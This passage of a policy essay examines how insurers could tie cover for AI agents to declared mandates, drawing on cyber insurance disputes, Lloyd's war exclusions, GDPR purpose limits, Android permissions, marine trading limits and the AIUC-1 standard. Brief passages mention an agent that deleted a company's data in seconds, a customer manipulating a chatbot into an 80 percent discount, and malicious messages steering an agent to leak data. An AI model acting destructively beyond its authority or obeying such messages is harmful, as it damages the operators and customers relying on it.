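The second, much shorter dispute involved International Control Services (ICS), an electronics maker in Decatur, Illinois. In December 2020, hackers broke into its systems with an administrator's username and password. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, is designed to stop this kind of attack. ICS told the insurer Travelers about the attack when it applied for cover and said it had improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

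Travelers also required the chief executive to sign a separate form about multi-factor authentication. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication as a Prerequisite to Cyber Liability Coverage* (2022), the chief executive promised that ICS would use multi-factor authentication for web-based email, remote access, and administrators' access to directory services, backups, network equipment and servers.

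The policy took effect on April 4, 2022, with a limit of $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022). In May, hackers infected a server with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. It refunded the premium and sued to rescind the policy on July 6.

ICS gave in after 51 days. In a joint filing on August 26, the two sides agreed that the policy was "null and void, from its inception" and would cover no claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). Each side paid its own legal costs. The judgment rests on ICS's consent, so no court tested Travelers' evidence or decided whether the chief executive had lied or misunderstood the form.

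ICS might have lost its cover even if its misstatement was innocent. *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*, by the insurance broker Lockton, explains that American insurers can generally rescind a policy over an unintentional misstatement. The misstatement must be material to the risk the insurer took on, but it need not relate to the claim. If the retailer wrongly stated that its agent could not change customers' accounts, its insurer might rescind the whole policy after a loss involving only refunds. A scope-based exclusion would remove cover only for the account changes.

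Data Center Knowledge's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* reports that investigators found no multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged in its complaint that ICS used it on its firewall. By that account, the sentence "We use multi-factor authentication" would have been true, and ICS's statement was false only because the form listed servers separately. ICS had no chance to word the statement more vaguely, because Travelers wrote it and ICS's chief executive only signed it.

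An AI insurer could similarly leave operators much less room to be vague by asking yes-or-no questions about the agent's credentials instead of giving them an empty box labelled "Describe what your agent may do."

### Merck and the word "hostile"

In both of those disputes, the insurer wanted to hold a customer to a precise statement. The drug company Merck and its insurers instead argued over vague words that the insurers had put in the policy.

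On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya reached Merck through M.E. Doc, an accounting program Merck used in Ukraine. Someone had broken into the software company's systems and hidden the malware in its updates. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. It also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia.

Merck had 26 property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They covered all risks they did not exclude, and expressly counted corruption of computer data as damage. But they excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely organized the attack. The insurers refused to pay, but some later settled, which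 left eight disputing just under $700 million.

The eight insurers argued that "hostile" covers any government act that reflects ill will or a desire to harm. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected this reading. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and judges had never applied one like this outside a war or concerted military action. An attack on a company that sold accounting software to civilian customers was neither, so the court did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible. It also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

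The trial judge had said more bluntly that insurers had used almost the same wording for many years, knew cyberattacks were becoming more common, and "did nothing to change the language". The judge concluded that Merck was entitled to assume the exclusion meant traditional warfare.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties reached a confidential settlement in January 2024, before the court ruled (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024). The court dismissed the case in a one-sentence order (*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2024).

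Insurers began rewriting their exclusions well before then. By January 2022, a month after the trial judge's ruling, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, had published four model clauses for cyber policies. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) compares them. The strictest excludes every loss from a state's cyber operations. A milder one excludes losses from retaliation between seven named countries and from operations with a "major detrimental impact" on how a state functions. If the victim's government has not said who was responsible, the insurer has to prove which state was.

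The new clauses address cyberattacks directly, so insurers don't have to stretch the word "hostile" to cover them, but they are not obviously clearer about where the exclusion stops. Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) warned that the clauses left key terms undefined and so risked new disputes. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) does define an "essential service" as one that is essential for a state's vital functions, and gives banks, health care and utilities as examples. A court would still have to decide how much damage is "major".

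Lloyd's sorted the growing variety of clauses into types. Its *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) lists seven and requires insurers to report twice a year which ones they use. The reporting dates are for direct insurance, not reinsurance.

| Type | What the clause excludes | Lloyd's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks | Allowed |
| 2 | Attacks that are part of a war, and all losses from other attacks that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
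| 3 | As type 2, but a non-war attack remains covered outside the impaired state | Allowed |
| 4 | As type 3, but a wartime attack also remains covered outside the warring states | Not allowed from January 2025 |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but "significant impairment" depends on a state responding with force and on broad damage to infrastructure | Allowed |
| 6 | Non-compliant clauses that Lloyd's has temporarily permitted | Allowed until the permission expires |
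| 7 | Other non-compliant clauses, or no clause at all | Not allowed from July 2024 |

Small differences between clause types can determine whether a large loss is covered. If a state-backed cyberattack that was not part of a war badly impaired Ukraine and spread to an American drug company, a type 2 clause would exclude the company's loss, while a type 3 clause would leave it covered.

The ban on type 7 clauses came seven years after NotPetya, and the drafting has continued. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists insurers' own versions. It notes that the one from the insurer Beazley lacks terms on attribution, so insurers using it would have to explain their approach to Lloyd's. An operator might therefore profit from loose wording in an AI policy for several years, although its insurer could change the wording at the next renewal.

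Merck also had an advantage that a retailer with a vague mandate would lack, because its insurers had written the doubtful words.

### Did the questionnaires make customers safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers' demands did little to make companies more secure, and that AI insurance will probably fail in the same way. Better security might have justified a few ugly disputes.

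They argue that long questionnaires, the industry's standard way of assessing a customer's security, often miss how the customer has actually set up safeguards such as encryption or multi-factor authentication. Insurers could inspect more closely, but customers and brokers dislike intrusive checks, and an insurer that insists on them risks losing business to one that doesn't. Because the questionnaires reveal so little, most premiums depend on the customer's revenue or industry, and a company that spends money on security often gets no discount.

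This is better evidence about premiums than any yet available for AI agents. An operator benefits from declaring a broader mandate if the insurer doesn't charge for it, and Schwarcz and Wolff describe an established insurance market that mostly didn't charge for differences in security. In the refund model, a retailer with a broad mandate should pay $19,000 if its agent's credentials are tight and $28,500 if they are loose. An insurer that can't tell two such retailers apart might charge both the average, $23,750. The careful retailer would then overpay by $4,750, and the careless one would underpay by the same amount.

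Insurers also often had too little data to tell which security controls worked best, though they commonly required firewalls and encryption. For most of cyber insurance's history, companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

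Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, except for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. When an agent orders unwanted supplies or sends money to the wrong place, outsiders may never hear of it. Experts also agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will help customers limit their liability, perhaps by requiring "symbolic safeguards", without making the systems much safer. They would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents.

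Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurer that would gain if policymakers came to rely on insurers. The essay discloses this connection and states that Trout finished the underlying research before joining AIUC and that the company did not pay for it.

Trout accepts that cyber insurers struggled, but argues that they have recently begun to learn. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and get information from the big cloud providers, so they depend less on an annual questionnaire. They also agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication, which seems worth requiring. Farella Braun + Martel cite a year-long study by Google and two universities in which multi-factor authentication blocked every automated attack on users'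 Google accounts, 99 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 66 percent of targeted ones.

Trout argues that even a premium that ignores precautions can discourage excessive activity if it varies by industry and rises with a company's size and the scale of its AI deployment. This may work for a developer deciding how widely to release a model. It does much less to discourage broad mandates, because a retailer that gives its agent unlimited refund authority has not changed its size, its industry or the number of agents it runs.

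Trout also points out that insurers' payouts on cyber policies are manageable relative to premiums. That shows the business is profitable, but it doesn't show that customers have become more secure, because tripling premiums can improve the ratio as much as preventing claims. Neither essay compares breaches at similar companies with and without insurance, which would be the best comparison. Even that would be hard to interpret, since insurers prefer customers who are already careful.

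Trout's best examples come from outside cyber insurance. American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Insurers of nuclear power stations inspect the plants and help to accredit their operators. Insurers were not the only reason factories and reactors became safer, but in both cases they inspected the equipment themselves instead of relying on customers' descriptions of it.

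Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than the titles of their essays suggest. They are right about insurance that relies on questionnaires, and Trout mostly describes what insurers could achieve if they stopped relying on them. Trout offers little to contradict Schwarcz and Wolff's view that a self-written description doesn't, by itself, make the customer safer.

### Lawyers and incident reports

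They also agree that insurers often provide a lawyer to oversee the investigation after a breach, a practice that bears directly on what companies write down. American law generally lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyer out of a lawsuit, so an opponent may be unable to obtain findings that pass through the lawyer.

According to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, in case the information turns up in court. Insurers' claims files can then lack the facts needed to work out which safeguards prevent breaches. Trout concedes that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that suffered the breach, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may reduce the company's legal risk, but the company learns less about how to prevent the next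 breach. The concession carries some weight because it runs against Trout's own case. Neither essay gives a more precise frequency than "sometimes".

The Cottage papers suggest another reason for caution. Columbia appointed a lawyer to help Cottage respond to the breach and paid for forensic experts, but reserved its right to refuse the claim. It later based its lawsuit on security failings it had learned of while investigating. Columbia did not say that the lawyer or the experts had told it anything, but a company in Cottage's position would have good reason to worry about what anyone put in writing.

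The retailer could have the same worry after its agent's weekend of mistaken refunds. If an engineer writes, "The agent had no authority to issue these," that sentence could cost the retailer $1 million under a scope-based exclusion. If the engineer instead writes, "We let it issue whatever it liked," any customers harmed by the loss could use that to help prove that the retailer was careless. So the retailer's lawyer might well prefer that the engineer write neither.

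This evidence concerns reports written after a loss, when the company already knows what it might have to hide. A mandate is written before any loss, and a retailer can't leave it blank because engineers need it to set up the agent. Cyber insurance is therefore a better guide to what will happen to agents' incident reports and logs than to their mandates.

Trout proposes that governments require disclosure and, for certain catastrophic harms, hold AI developers liable without proof of negligence. A candid report does a developer less damage when nobody has to prove negligence. The proposal wouldn't help the retailer with its insurer, because their dispute is about authority.

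### From security controls to mandates

An investigator can check whether a server asks for a second proof of identity by trying to log in. The check has to cover every server, as ICS learned, but the result for each is yes or no. The breadth of a mandate is a matter of degree, and no fact could make "The agent may refund any amount" false, because the statement records how much authority the retailer has chosen to give.

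Rescission therefore deters only some kinds of misleading mandate. ICS lost its policy because it had claimed a restriction it did not have, and an operator that presents a written $200 limit as a technically enforced one runs the same risk. An operator that declares more authority than its agent needs has not obviously misstated anything, so its insurer would have little basis for rescinding the policy.

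Permissions are much more like security controls. An insurer could ask the retailer to attempt a $201 refund in a test environment and see whether the system blocks it. The continuous scanning that Trout describes might extend to agents' credentials, although much of the relevant information is in the customer's accounts, where an outside scan can't reach.

If their insurers were right, Cottage and ICS both overstated how restricted and well protected their systems were, presumably to get cover. A scope-based exclusion would encourage the opposite error, declaring too broad a mandate. But a retailer applying for AI insurance would feel the same pressure as Cottage and ICS to declare a narrow one, and would want a broad one only when making a claim. Vague wording is tempting partly because the retailer can present it as narrow when applying and as broad when claiming.

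Two disputes are too few to show how common overstatement was, and lawsuits are a biased sample because an insurer has no reason to sue a customer whose security was better than declared. Still, AI insurers that require a narrow mandate for coverage should expect some operators to declare mandates narrower than the access their agents' credentials allow.

Breadth can be measured even though it is a matter of degree. Lloyd's faced the same difficulty with war exclusions, and sorted them by which attacks they excluded and where the loss occurred. Insurers could sort mandates similarly, from agents that only read data to agents that can move unlimited sums without approval. The retailer's broad mandate would be easy to place on this scale, but an underwriter could not place "reasonable steps to resolve customer complaints" without asking what the agent's credentials allow.

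## Do people write broader or vaguer declarations when other rules depend on them?

Cottage Health and ICS faced disputes over how they had described their security, not over what they planned to do. Three other fields are closer parallels to an agent mandate because people write down an intended scope and face consequences under rules that depend on it. European companies state why they collect personal data, app developers list what their software may access on a phone, and shipowners agree where their ships will sail.

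### Why a company collects data

Under EU law, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes, and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. The rule predates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A company that states more purposes has a better argument for using the data in more ways. Unlike the retailer with the refund agent, it doesn't pay a higher premium for doing so, so the temptation to add purposes should be fairly strong.

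In a 2013 opinion on the rule, the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of the EU's data protection regulators, gave four examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". It also told companies not to use one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to it. IMY's *The GDPR fundamental principles*, the Swedish regulator's guidance on the newer law, repeats three of the four examples. A mandate to take "reasonable steps to resolve customer complaints" would be as vague as these examples.

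The regulators considered two tests for judging a new use of old data. A formal test compares the new use with the company's original wording, while a substantive test also considers the context and what customers would reasonably have expected. The regulators preferred the substantive test, partly because a formal one might encourage companies to write in increasingly legalistic ways "with a view to ensure a margin for further data processing". This closely resembles the worry about scope-based rules, but the regulators were predicting companies' behavior, not measuring it.

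One of their examples is a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. The shop can obviously use a customer's address for each delivery. If the shop wants to send the customer offers for organic cheese, or pass their purchase history to a new butcher nearby, someone has to weigh the circumstances. Secretly giving bigger discounts to people with Windows computers than to people with Apple ones is very probably an incompatible use.

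Careful wording helps a company much less under this test, because regulators reconstruct the real purpose from the facts if the stated one is misleading or inconsistent. The Article 29 Working Party's *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), the press release for the opinion, adds that a company cannot legitimize an incompatible use by issuing a new privacy policy.

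An insurance policy that ties cover to a named mandate is closer to the formal test. The retailer's insurer would start from the document's wording, which no regulator would have reviewed on the customers' behalf. Vague mandates are therefore less restrained than vague purposes.

### What happened to privacy policies

*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covers 1996 to 2021, reports that the average privacy policy doubled in length in ten years and quadrupled after 2000. Both the GDPR and California's Consumer Privacy Act led to significant increases. But policies were growing well before the GDPR, and the GDPR requires companies to explain more, such as how long they keep data. Length alone is therefore weak evidence that companies were trying to give themselves more freedom.

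*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the GDPR took effect. Policies on websites popular in the EU grew by an average of 35 percent in word count, and those in a worldwide sample by 25 percent. More than 45 percent of all the policies changed between March and July 2018, so the law clearly prompted much of the rewriting.

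The researchers used software to label each passage, then scored how specifically each policy described its practices. "We collect your personal information" would score lower than "We collect your health data".

| Change in specificity | EU sample | Worldwide sample |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Less specific | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Linden and colleagues attribute the losses to companies covering more practices in more general terms. For example, the Human Rights Campaign, an American advocacy group, added a passage allowing it to release unspecified information when "in our sole discretion" this was reasonably necessary for purposes such as protecting its rights or property.

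The gains may be less reassuring than they look. On two of the eight measures, a policy's score was the share of purposes on a fixed list that it mentioned. A shop that used to collect addresses only for delivery, and now lists delivery, advertising and analytics, would score as more specific. Its declaration would be broader, though perhaps no less clear. On two other measures, covering the types of data that companies collect or share, the policies that became more specific did not outnumber those that became less specific in either sample.

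Some companies also dropped promises. In about 11.7 percent of policies, companies stopped explaining how they would notify people of changes to their privacy practices, the largest decline among the seven legal requirements that Linden and colleagues checked. In their example, OnlyFans had promised to notify users of material changes, but its later policy had no similar statement. This resembles a retailer removing the $200 limit from its mandate. Other companies, including the New York Times, added promises to notify users.

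Policies became longer and covered more, but the evidence on vagueness is mixed. The researchers did not check the specificity scores by hand, so labelling errors may explain part of the small net gain in specificity. The law caused much of the rewriting, but the researchers could not distinguish companies that wanted more freedom from companies that added required information badly.

### Android apps that ask for too much

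Android developers face a related choice when they list the permissions an app wants, such as access to the camera or the user's contacts. In early versions of Android, users saw this list before installing the app and had to accept all of it or cancel. A developer who listed more permissions than the app needed therefore also got more access once a user accepted. An operator, by contrast, can broaden a mandate without changing what its agent can do.

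Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, built a tool called Stowaway to find permissions that apps requested but didn't need. They ran it on 940 apps, most of them among the most popular free ones, and found that about a third requested unnecessary permissions. They also checked 40 of the apps by hand, including 18 that Stowaway had flagged, and confirmed that 17 of those 18 had unnecessary permissions.

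Apps that requested unnecessary permissions usually requested only a few. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyze fully, 56 percent had one unnecessary permission and 94 percent had four or fewer. Developers trying to get as much access as possible would presumably have requested more.

Most of the causes the researchers could identify were mistakes. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 programming functions, while the researchers found 1,259 that needed one. Some developers copied wrong advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Others asked for a permission that a different app needed. Of the apps that requested camera access unnecessarily, 81 percent opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission to take the picture.

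Felt and colleagues found one Android rule that gave developers a reason to request permissions before they needed them. Android would not automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version, so a developer who expected to need the camera later could avoid this problem by requesting it early. Felt and colleagues mention this as a possible motive but don't estimate how many developers acted on it.

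The retailer would have a similar reason to declare a broad mandate if its insurer made later changes to the mandate slow or expensive. It might include account changes that the agent didn't yet need, in case its engineers wanted them later.

### Did prompts and warnings help?

Android 6.0, released in late 2015, made apps ask for sensitive permissions while the user was running them, instead of all at once before installation. Developers had three years to adopt the new system. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) followed 13,599 popular apps for 24 months and found that those that habitually requested too many permissions took longer to switch. Delays were more likely when the permissions were not essential to the app.

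This is the best evidence in any of the three fields that people protected excessive scope on purpose. Mayya and Viswanathan rejected two other explanations for the delay, that upgrading was too expensive and that users didn't want it. They suggest that some apps made money from users' data, often through advertising networks. The delay also hurt the apps in the marketplace, so their developers seem to have valued the access enough to accept that harm. But these developers wanted the data itself, whereas an operator that broadens its mandate only on paper wants the insurance money.

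*DPerm* (2017) identifies 24 other apps that switched to the new system and still listed permissions they didn't use. Some developers had added a permission because they thought they might need it, then found that they didn't. An unused entry did little harm on Android 6, because the app never asked the user for that access, but on older phones the app still got the access. In 14 of the 24 apps, the extra permission belonged to the same group as one the app used, so users would not have noticed it.

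Apps also added permissions after release. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) covered 20 months and found that every three months, about 25,000 of the store's 1.6 million apps (under 2 percent) asked for more of the permissions that protect sensitive data. Free and highly popular apps were more likely to ask, which fits the advertising explanation, though popular apps may also add more features.

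It is hard to tell whether over-requesting became more common. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) reports it in about 65 percent of apps in Google's store and 82 percent in Chinese app stores, compared with one-third in 2011. But the measured share depends heavily on the tool. According to *NatiDroid* (2021), two earlier datasets matching functions to the permissions they need would label about 96 percent of apps as over-requesting, and would wrongly flag at least one permission in about 71 percent of third-party apps. Some of the apparent increase may therefore be measurement error. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) describes further restrictions, including one-time permissions and the ability to revoke a permission after installation, but notes that apps can still request far more permissions than they need.

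Warnings seem to have led many app developers to request fewer permissions. In August 2017 Google began comparing each new app with roughly 150 to 200 similar ones. If the new app requested a permission that almost none of the others did, Google warned the developer before publication, but the developer could ignore the warning. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers removed permissions from 59 percent of the apps that received a warning.

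The researchers worked for Google, and some of those developers would have removed permissions anyway. The message also said that unnecessary requests could affect an app's visibility in the store, which is a mild threat from the store's owner. Still, if most developers had badly wanted the extra access, fewer would probably have removed permissions in response to a warning they could ignore.

The Android declarations were often too broad, but not especially vague, because developers chose from a fixed list. Convenience and confusion explain much of the excess, and the update rule and the value of users' data may explain some of the rest. Mandates for AI agents could become too broad for similarly mundane reasons, such as an operator copying a template or forgetting to remove a function it had only tested. Unneeded breadth is therefore weak evidence of motive, as is vague wording.

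Peddinti and colleagues thought their comparison gave developers little reason to game it, because only the developer saw the warning. Operators would have more reason to game a similar comparison if it affected their premiums.

### Where a ship may sail

Marine insurance is the closest of the three parallels, because the declared scope directly affects whether an insurer pays. A ship's policy often limits where the ship may go. The owner promises to keep the ship within those waters (a "warranty" in marine insurance) and may lose cover if it leaves them.

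An owner could avoid this danger by asking for worldwide limits, but would normally pay for waters the ship might never visit. Many policies offer an alternative. In a yacht policy from the Polish insurer PZU, the owner promises not to sail outside the stated limits, but if the owner gives notice beforehand, the yacht is "held covered on terms to be agreed". This means the insurance continues and the two sides settle the extra premium or other conditions.

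Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose a shipowner trades in the Baltic but has a 10 percent chance each year of being offered one profitable voyage to West Africa. The insurer charges an extra $40,000 a year for worldwide limits, because owners who ask for them tend to sail far and often. It charges $15,000 for a single voyage outside the Baltic.

With a held-covered clause, the owner expects to pay 10 percent of $15,000, or $1,500 a year. Worldwide limits would be cheaper only if the owner expected at least three such voyages a year. Without the clause, an owner whose insurer refused to change the policy would have to pay the $40,000 in advance, turn down the voyage or sail uninsured. The clause makes a narrow declaration less risky, so the owner has much less reason to declare worldwide limits.

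This arrangement works only if owners have to give notice. If they could wait until after a loss, they would pay the extra premium only for voyages that went wrong. Suppose ships make 20 voyages outside their limits, each with an extra premium of $15,000, and one ship sinks. The insurer would collect $15,000 instead of $300,000 and still have to pay for the ship.

Courts have enforced these conditions. The owner of the *Arctic Mist* broke the trading limits in his policy and lost the ship. Judge Wright, writing for an American appeals court, ruled that the held-covered clause did not help him because he had not met its conditions.

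An owner sometimes learns of a breach too late to give notice in advance. A steamship might leave port with what seems to be enough coal, then run short in bad weather. Some clauses keep the cover in force in such cases, at a premium the parties arrange later. *Marine Cargo Insurance* describes a related provision for a changed voyage, under which the cargo owner must give prompt notice and the two sides can then agree rates and terms, if cover is available on market terms. Tying the terms to the market makes it harder for an insurer to demand an excessive price from someone whose goods are already at sea.

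War insurance often takes the opposite approach, covering the whole world except for a list of dangerous areas. The English Court of Appeal's *Oceanus Capital SARL v Lloyds Insurance Company S.A* (2026) describes such a policy. The shipowner promised that the ship would not enter or sail towards the listed areas, which included Ukraine's territorial waters, unless the underwriters agreed in return for an additional premium. This gives the underwriters more control than the yacht clause does, because they can refuse. It also leaves the shipowner little room for creative drafting, since the policy uses a standard market list.

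These clauses show how an insurer can make a narrow declaration attractive, but not how many shipowners would otherwise have declared wider waters. Vagueness is a smaller problem because both sides can usually find the boundary on a chart and check the ship's position against it. When owners declare narrow limits, the rule and its price are probably much of the reason, though an owner whose ships never leave the Baltic would have little use for wider limits anyway.

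Agents differ from ships when it comes to giving notice. A captain can usually contact the owner well before the ship reaches the edge of its permitted waters. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds, and nobody there knew it was about to. A held-covered clause for agents would therefore probably need software that stops the agent at the limit until someone has given notice.

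It would also need a clear limit. If the mandate allows refunds of up to $200, the retailer can tell its insurer that it wants to refund $900. If the mandate only says to take "reasonable steps", the retailer might not know that it has anything to report.

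## Do AI underwriting standards make operators state scope precisely?

A marine insurer can check a ship's position against a chart, but an underwriter has to piece together an AI agent's limits from the operator's application, an outside audit, tests of the agent and records of its use. The retailer could pass some of these checks just by having a mandate. Others would show that the mandate is vague, or that it limits refunds to $200 while the agent's login allows any amount.

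### Questions on the application

Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask whether an agent serves customers or works only inside the business, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and how open-ended its use is. Some insurers will probably ask less. The sample questions Hopkins showed Lloyd's insurers did not cover what an agent is allowed to do.

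The question about open-endedness comes closest to testing a mandate's precision. An honest retailer with a "reasonable steps" mandate would have to admit that its agent's job is fairly open-ended, and the underwriter could then charge more or ask for a list of permitted actions. But the retailer could instead answer "refunds and complaints", which sounds much narrower than it is.

Requests for technical records leave operators less room for creative wording. Trout and colleagues would have underwriters examine the agent's access-control configuration, its test and incident logs, and ideally how often people override it. The configuration determines what the agent's login allows, so an underwriter who compared it with the mandate would find the unlimited refunds. A signed description of the configuration would be much weaker evidence, as Travelers discovered with ICS.

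Underwriters could also find out whether the people in charge of an agent understand the risks. One suggested test is whether they know best practices such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have permission to do at most two of these three things:

- process untrusted input;
- access non-public data;
- communicate externally or make material internal changes.

An agent that can do all three is dangerous because a malicious message could make it find private data and then leak or alter it. The retailer's agent breaks the rule because it reads messages from anyone, sees customers' orders and can change their accounts. An underwriter can tell this from the permissions alone, and rewording the mandate would not change the result.

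Trout and colleagues still consider questionnaires insufficient because they are slow, rigid and binary, and a yearly form captures only a snapshot. Policyholders also often answer incorrectly, whether deliberately or through misunderstanding. The founder of PocketOS would have answered incorrectly by mistake, because he didn't know what the company's access token could do.

A yearly form also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase between yearly renewals. A vague mandate can therefore become broader without anyone editing it. If the retailer upgrades the model and leaves the agent with broad access to its systems, "reasonable steps to resolve customer complaints" might mean sending an apology and a refund this year and reorganizing the returns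 database next year.

### Testing the agent

Trout and colleagues propose repeated technical tests as the remedy. A performance evaluation measures how often a system fails under normal conditions. For the refund agent, a tester could submit 1,000 ordinary complaints and count the refunds above $200. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to break the system, much as the British shop's customer spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80 percent discount. Performance evaluations help an insurer estimate the chance of a loss, *p* in the refund model, while red teaming gives an idea of how large the loss, *L*, could get.

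Both tests measure behavior directly, so they can expose a mismatch between the mandate and the permissions, but they are less useful for exposing a vague mandate. If the mandate caps refunds at $200, a tester who gets the agent to refund $900 has found a clear failure. If the mandate allows "reasonable steps", the tester first has to persuade someone that $900 was unreasonable.

Testing costs money and requires the operator to let outsiders into its systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward deeper access with meaningfully lower premiums. They point out that nuclear insurers already vary premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. A similar discount for AI agents would interest most operators, though insurers would need some evidence that the tests predict claims.

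### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, published by AIUC, the insurance company where Trout works. Accredited outside auditors examine a company's controls, AIUC runs technical tests, and AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the requirements and controls released on July 15, 2026. Five of the 51 active requirements bear most directly on an agent's scope, and the examples in the right-hand column apply them to the retailer.

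| Subject | What the requirement covers | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| System access (B006) | Safeguards against agents "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges" | The agent's login cannot change accounts |
| Tool calls (D003) | Safeguards against "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their intended scope" | The payment system rejects a $201 refund |
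| Outputs (C004) | Safeguards against "out-of-scope outputs (e.g. political discussion, healthcare advice)" | The agent declines to discuss a customer's symptoms |
| Accountability (E004) | A record of which system changes "require formal review or approval", and who is accountable for each | A named manager approves a switch to a new model |
| Logging (E015) | Logs for "incident investigation, auditing, and explanation of AI system behavior" | The log contains the complaint and the agent's response |

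B006 is the most important of these for an insurer because it refers to both the agent's intended scope and its privileges. Its first listed control is a set of technical restrictions that confine the agent to its authorized scope. An auditor who applied this properly would object to the retailer's agent, which has a mandate for small refunds but a login that allows much more.

But the retailer could resolve the objection either by restricting the login or by declaring that unlimited refunds and account changes were always within the intended scope. The declaration takes a few minutes and no engineering. The standard can therefore reveal a mismatch between mandate and permissions without making the operator narrow the permissions. A scope-based exclusion would give the retailer another reason to choose the wider wording.

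None of the 51 requirements calls for a single document stating what the agent may do. The nearest equivalent is the "agent card", which declares an agent's capabilities, tools and permission scopes. AIUC lists it among the controls a company "may" adopt, not those it "should" adopt. Much of the standard therefore refers to an intended scope that the company seeking certification words for itself.

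A broader mandate also weakens the tests. Requirement D004 calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, including for unauthorized actions and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. A broader mandate leaves fewer acts for a tester to mark as out of scope, so it could make the certificate easier to earn. For example, if the mandate allows refunds of any amount, a $900 refund isn't a failure.

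AIUC-1 does force some precision about money. Its D003 controls include "rate limits and transaction caps" for autonomous tool use, and a transaction cap has to be a number. AIUC-1 has no rule against a retailer setting the cap at $10,000 instead of $200, but an underwriter who saw the higher number could charge a higher premium.

In an AIUC example very close to the retailer's situation, an agent attempts an unauthorized refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The evidence would include the tool authorization configuration, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls, followed by an independent test that attempts unauthorized actions. AIUC lists human approval for sensitive actions only as a supplemental control. An insurer with all this evidence would know a good deal about the agent's permissions even if it never saw the mandate.

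The accountability requirement lists changes that need approval, but it doesn't name wider credentials or higher refund limits, which an insurer would most want covered. The list includes the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, changes to guardrails or the user's workflow, and a catch-all for other material changes, such as a 10 percent shift in test performance. In the same filing, AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to treat changes to credentials, permissions and transaction authority as material. A cautious auditor would probably read the catch-all that way, but an engineer's request for wider credentials might also go through without the manager hearing of it.

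Logging is similar. A company should log inputs, processing steps and outputs, and the tool-call requirement says it should also track all tool calls. Recording human approvals and making logs tamper-evident are optional. In a dispute over a $900 refund, the insurer would particularly want to know whether a manager had approved it, and would want a log that the retailer couldn't have edited.

### Four revisions a year

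AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which suits a fast-moving technology but slightly changes what "AIUC-1 certified" means each time. According to *AIUC-1*, an unsigned wiki entry, the revision for the first quarter of 2026 changed 26 requirements and labelled the evidence for each as legal, technical, operational or third-party. It also added a scoping questionnaire specific to an agent's capabilities. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the January revision also introduced controls for voice agents. In the same quarter, AIUC merged a separate requirement to document change approvals into E004.

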